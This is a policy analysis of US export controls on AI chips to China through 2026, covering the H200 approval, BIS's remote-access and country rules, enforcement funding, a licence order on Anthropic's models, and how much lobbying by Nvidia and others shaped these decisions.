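Trump's approval of H200 sales to China excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Huang had also hoped to sell there. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the approval crazy and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic's earlier objection to the H20 applies more strongly to the H200, which has more memory and computing power.

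The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026. For buyers in China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The test now included memory bandwidth, which Anthropic had stressed in March 2025 and the October 2023 controls had not covered. But BIS set the bandwidth limit high enough for the H200 to qualify.

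An exporter must meet several conditions to get this review. It has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips;
- making the chips will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of its shipments to American customers.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could have sent up to 500,000 to China. The condition on factory capacity addresses the shortage Anthropic had described to BIS, and the one on orders resembles the GAIN AI Act. Supporters of the Act therefore got a weaker version of it a month after Congress dropped it. The Act would have given American customers a right to buy first, while BIS relies on the exporter's own account of its orders and can change its rule without a vote.

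BIS also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples of the chips, and buyers to screen anyone who uses them remotely. It kept the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company could therefore get permission to install H200s more easily in Beijing than in Singapore. The rule makes some sense if BIS feared losing track of chips in third countries, but it did little to slow Chinese AI development.

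### Why few H200s reached China

American approval mattered less than either Nvidia or Anthropic had expected. According to licensing records that a House committee released, BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). That was about 26 per cent of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to sell. If each chip counts as at least one H100, the approvals still roughly equalled everything that Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in 2026.

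The records list these chips as approved but not shipped. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China admitted its first H200s in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, under its own case-by-case import licences. It required the companies to hold most of their permitted purchases outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

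Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter it reported in November (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). That would be about 100,000 chips at the $23,500 price Anthropic had used for an H100, and probably fewer, since the H200 is a better chip. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026)). Chips had been piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld its approval.

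This counts against Nvidia's substitution claim, because Washington allowed the sales and Beijing protected its own industry anyway. Nvidia could reply that three years of American restrictions had taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and the record does not rule that out. Anthropic had correctly predicted that sales would not change China's course, but when it raised the alarm about the H200, it assumed that China would accept the chips.

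### The November 2026 rule

The rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule also regulated cloud computing, which BIS had left open since asking about it in October 2023. A licence is now necessary to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million:

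12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That limit is low, because 758 H100s running at their theoretical peak would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that BIS had once treated as marking the next generation of models. A Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres, but BIS adds together the chips at sites that are networked to work as one.

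This went against the wishes of BSA, the software lobby group to which Microsoft belongs. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), thinks BIS has substantially narrowed its old position that renting out computing power is not exporting, without abandoning it. BIS still regulates chip shipments rather than the rental itself, but it now considers who will rent the chips.

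BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. To use this exemption, a provider has to know what its customer is running. SIIA, another software association, had told BIS that cloud companies cannot see this. To apply the threshold itself, a provider only has to count rented chips.

#### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

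BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a higher risk of diversion there. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments. In the same document, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

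The result resembles OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to keep special limits for countries with a record of diversion and remove them for the rest. It is also close to Anthropic's request for extra conditions on high-risk countries, though BIS exempted American companies and did not require agreements between governments. The exemption especially suits Microsoft and Google, which can build in Malaysia without a licence for each order, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply.

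Nvidia loses some freedom to sell to its smaller customers but can still supply American cloud companies' sites. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027. None of the five companies is known to have filed a comment so far, so they may still request changes.

By late 2026, US export rules on China were looser in some ways and tighter in others than in May 2025. BIS could approve chips as powerful as the H200, but the best American chips remained under a presumption of denial. Chinese companies also found it harder to rent large amounts of computing power abroad.

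### Money for enforcement

Anthropic and Google had asked for more resources for BIS in March 2025, shortly before reports that the administration had decided on a 10.5 per cent cut. By July 2026 BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, an increase of 147 per cent, according to S&P Global (2026). This is the kind of funding Anthropic had wanted, but Congress decides how much BIS gets.

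The larger budget need not lead to more enforcement or to the policy that Anthropic had in mind. S&P Global also cites a finding by the think tank CSIS that BIS had added nobody to its Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations, since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Kessler told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

### Export controls on Anthropic's own models

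In June 2026 the government used its export powers against Anthropic. Shortly after the company released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lutnick informed it in writing that giving any foreign person access to them would require a licence. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government partly reversed the order after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

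Anthropic had repeatedly asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, which would have been much narrower than the June order. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights would have left foreign customers free to use the models over the internet. The June order applied to that use, including by foreigners living in the United States.

Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department had acted by private letter, and Kessler said it did not need the agreement of the other departments that review export licences. Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented and contrasted it with the administration's hands-off language in dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. Five months later, BIS removed the rule's control on model weights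 from its regulations but kept the power to send such letters.

### How much the companies influenced the decisions

No single company can take much credit for the rescission, because so many others supported it. Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip industry's association had all criticized the caps, as had leading senators from both parties, and Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from American allies. Trump was starting a tour in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and two days later he attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus. The caps would have hindered such deals, so he had a diplomatic reason to drop them whatever Nvidia or Microsoft said.

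Anthropic may have influenced the H20 restriction of April 2025, though this is unproven. It made its request a month before the decision, and the restriction's test used memory, the feature Anthropic had emphasised. But think tanks had made the same case about memory, and Anthropic could not keep the restriction in place once Nvidia and China both wanted something from Trump, though officials who shared its view in April may have lost the argument in July.

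The evidence for Nvidia's influence is better. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that the administration approved the H200 after "intense lobbying" by Huang. Huang also had direct access to Trump before the H20 reversal, which Lutnick then defended with Nvidia's own argument. Trump got progress on magnets and a 15 per cent government share of the revenue with the H20 reversal, and a 25 per cent share with the H200 approval. Persuasion and bargaining probably worked together, since the argument that selling chips is good for America is easier to accept when the government takes part of the revenue.

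The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections. The official documents mention neither claim. The January rule requires case-by-case judgement, but this account suggests that the result was partly settled in advance. It does not show that Nvidia asked Kessler to intervene. The licensing records also weaken the idea that Nvidia was specially favoured, because among the buyers that EconoTimes lists, BIS approved 300,000 chips from Nvidia's rival AMD and 272,000 from Nvidia.

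News of a meeting can also mislead. On 9 April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had backed away from restricting the H20 after Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. The government told Nvidia about the licence requirement the same day. A similar question about influence arose in 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about Anthropic's models with the White House before the June order. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. S&P Global reported that Kessler would not confirm the contact and told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

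The November 2026 rule had a different origin from any of these. Huang resigned on 12 November amid a scandal over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026), and returned after 11 days, according to Betz. BIS released the rule three days after he resigned, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. Officials are unlikely to have written such a long and technical rule in three days, and Wiley described it as long-awaited, so the scandal probably explains its timing more than its contents. According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so a company that had spent the year lobbying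 BIS had not been lobbying the agencies that wrote it.
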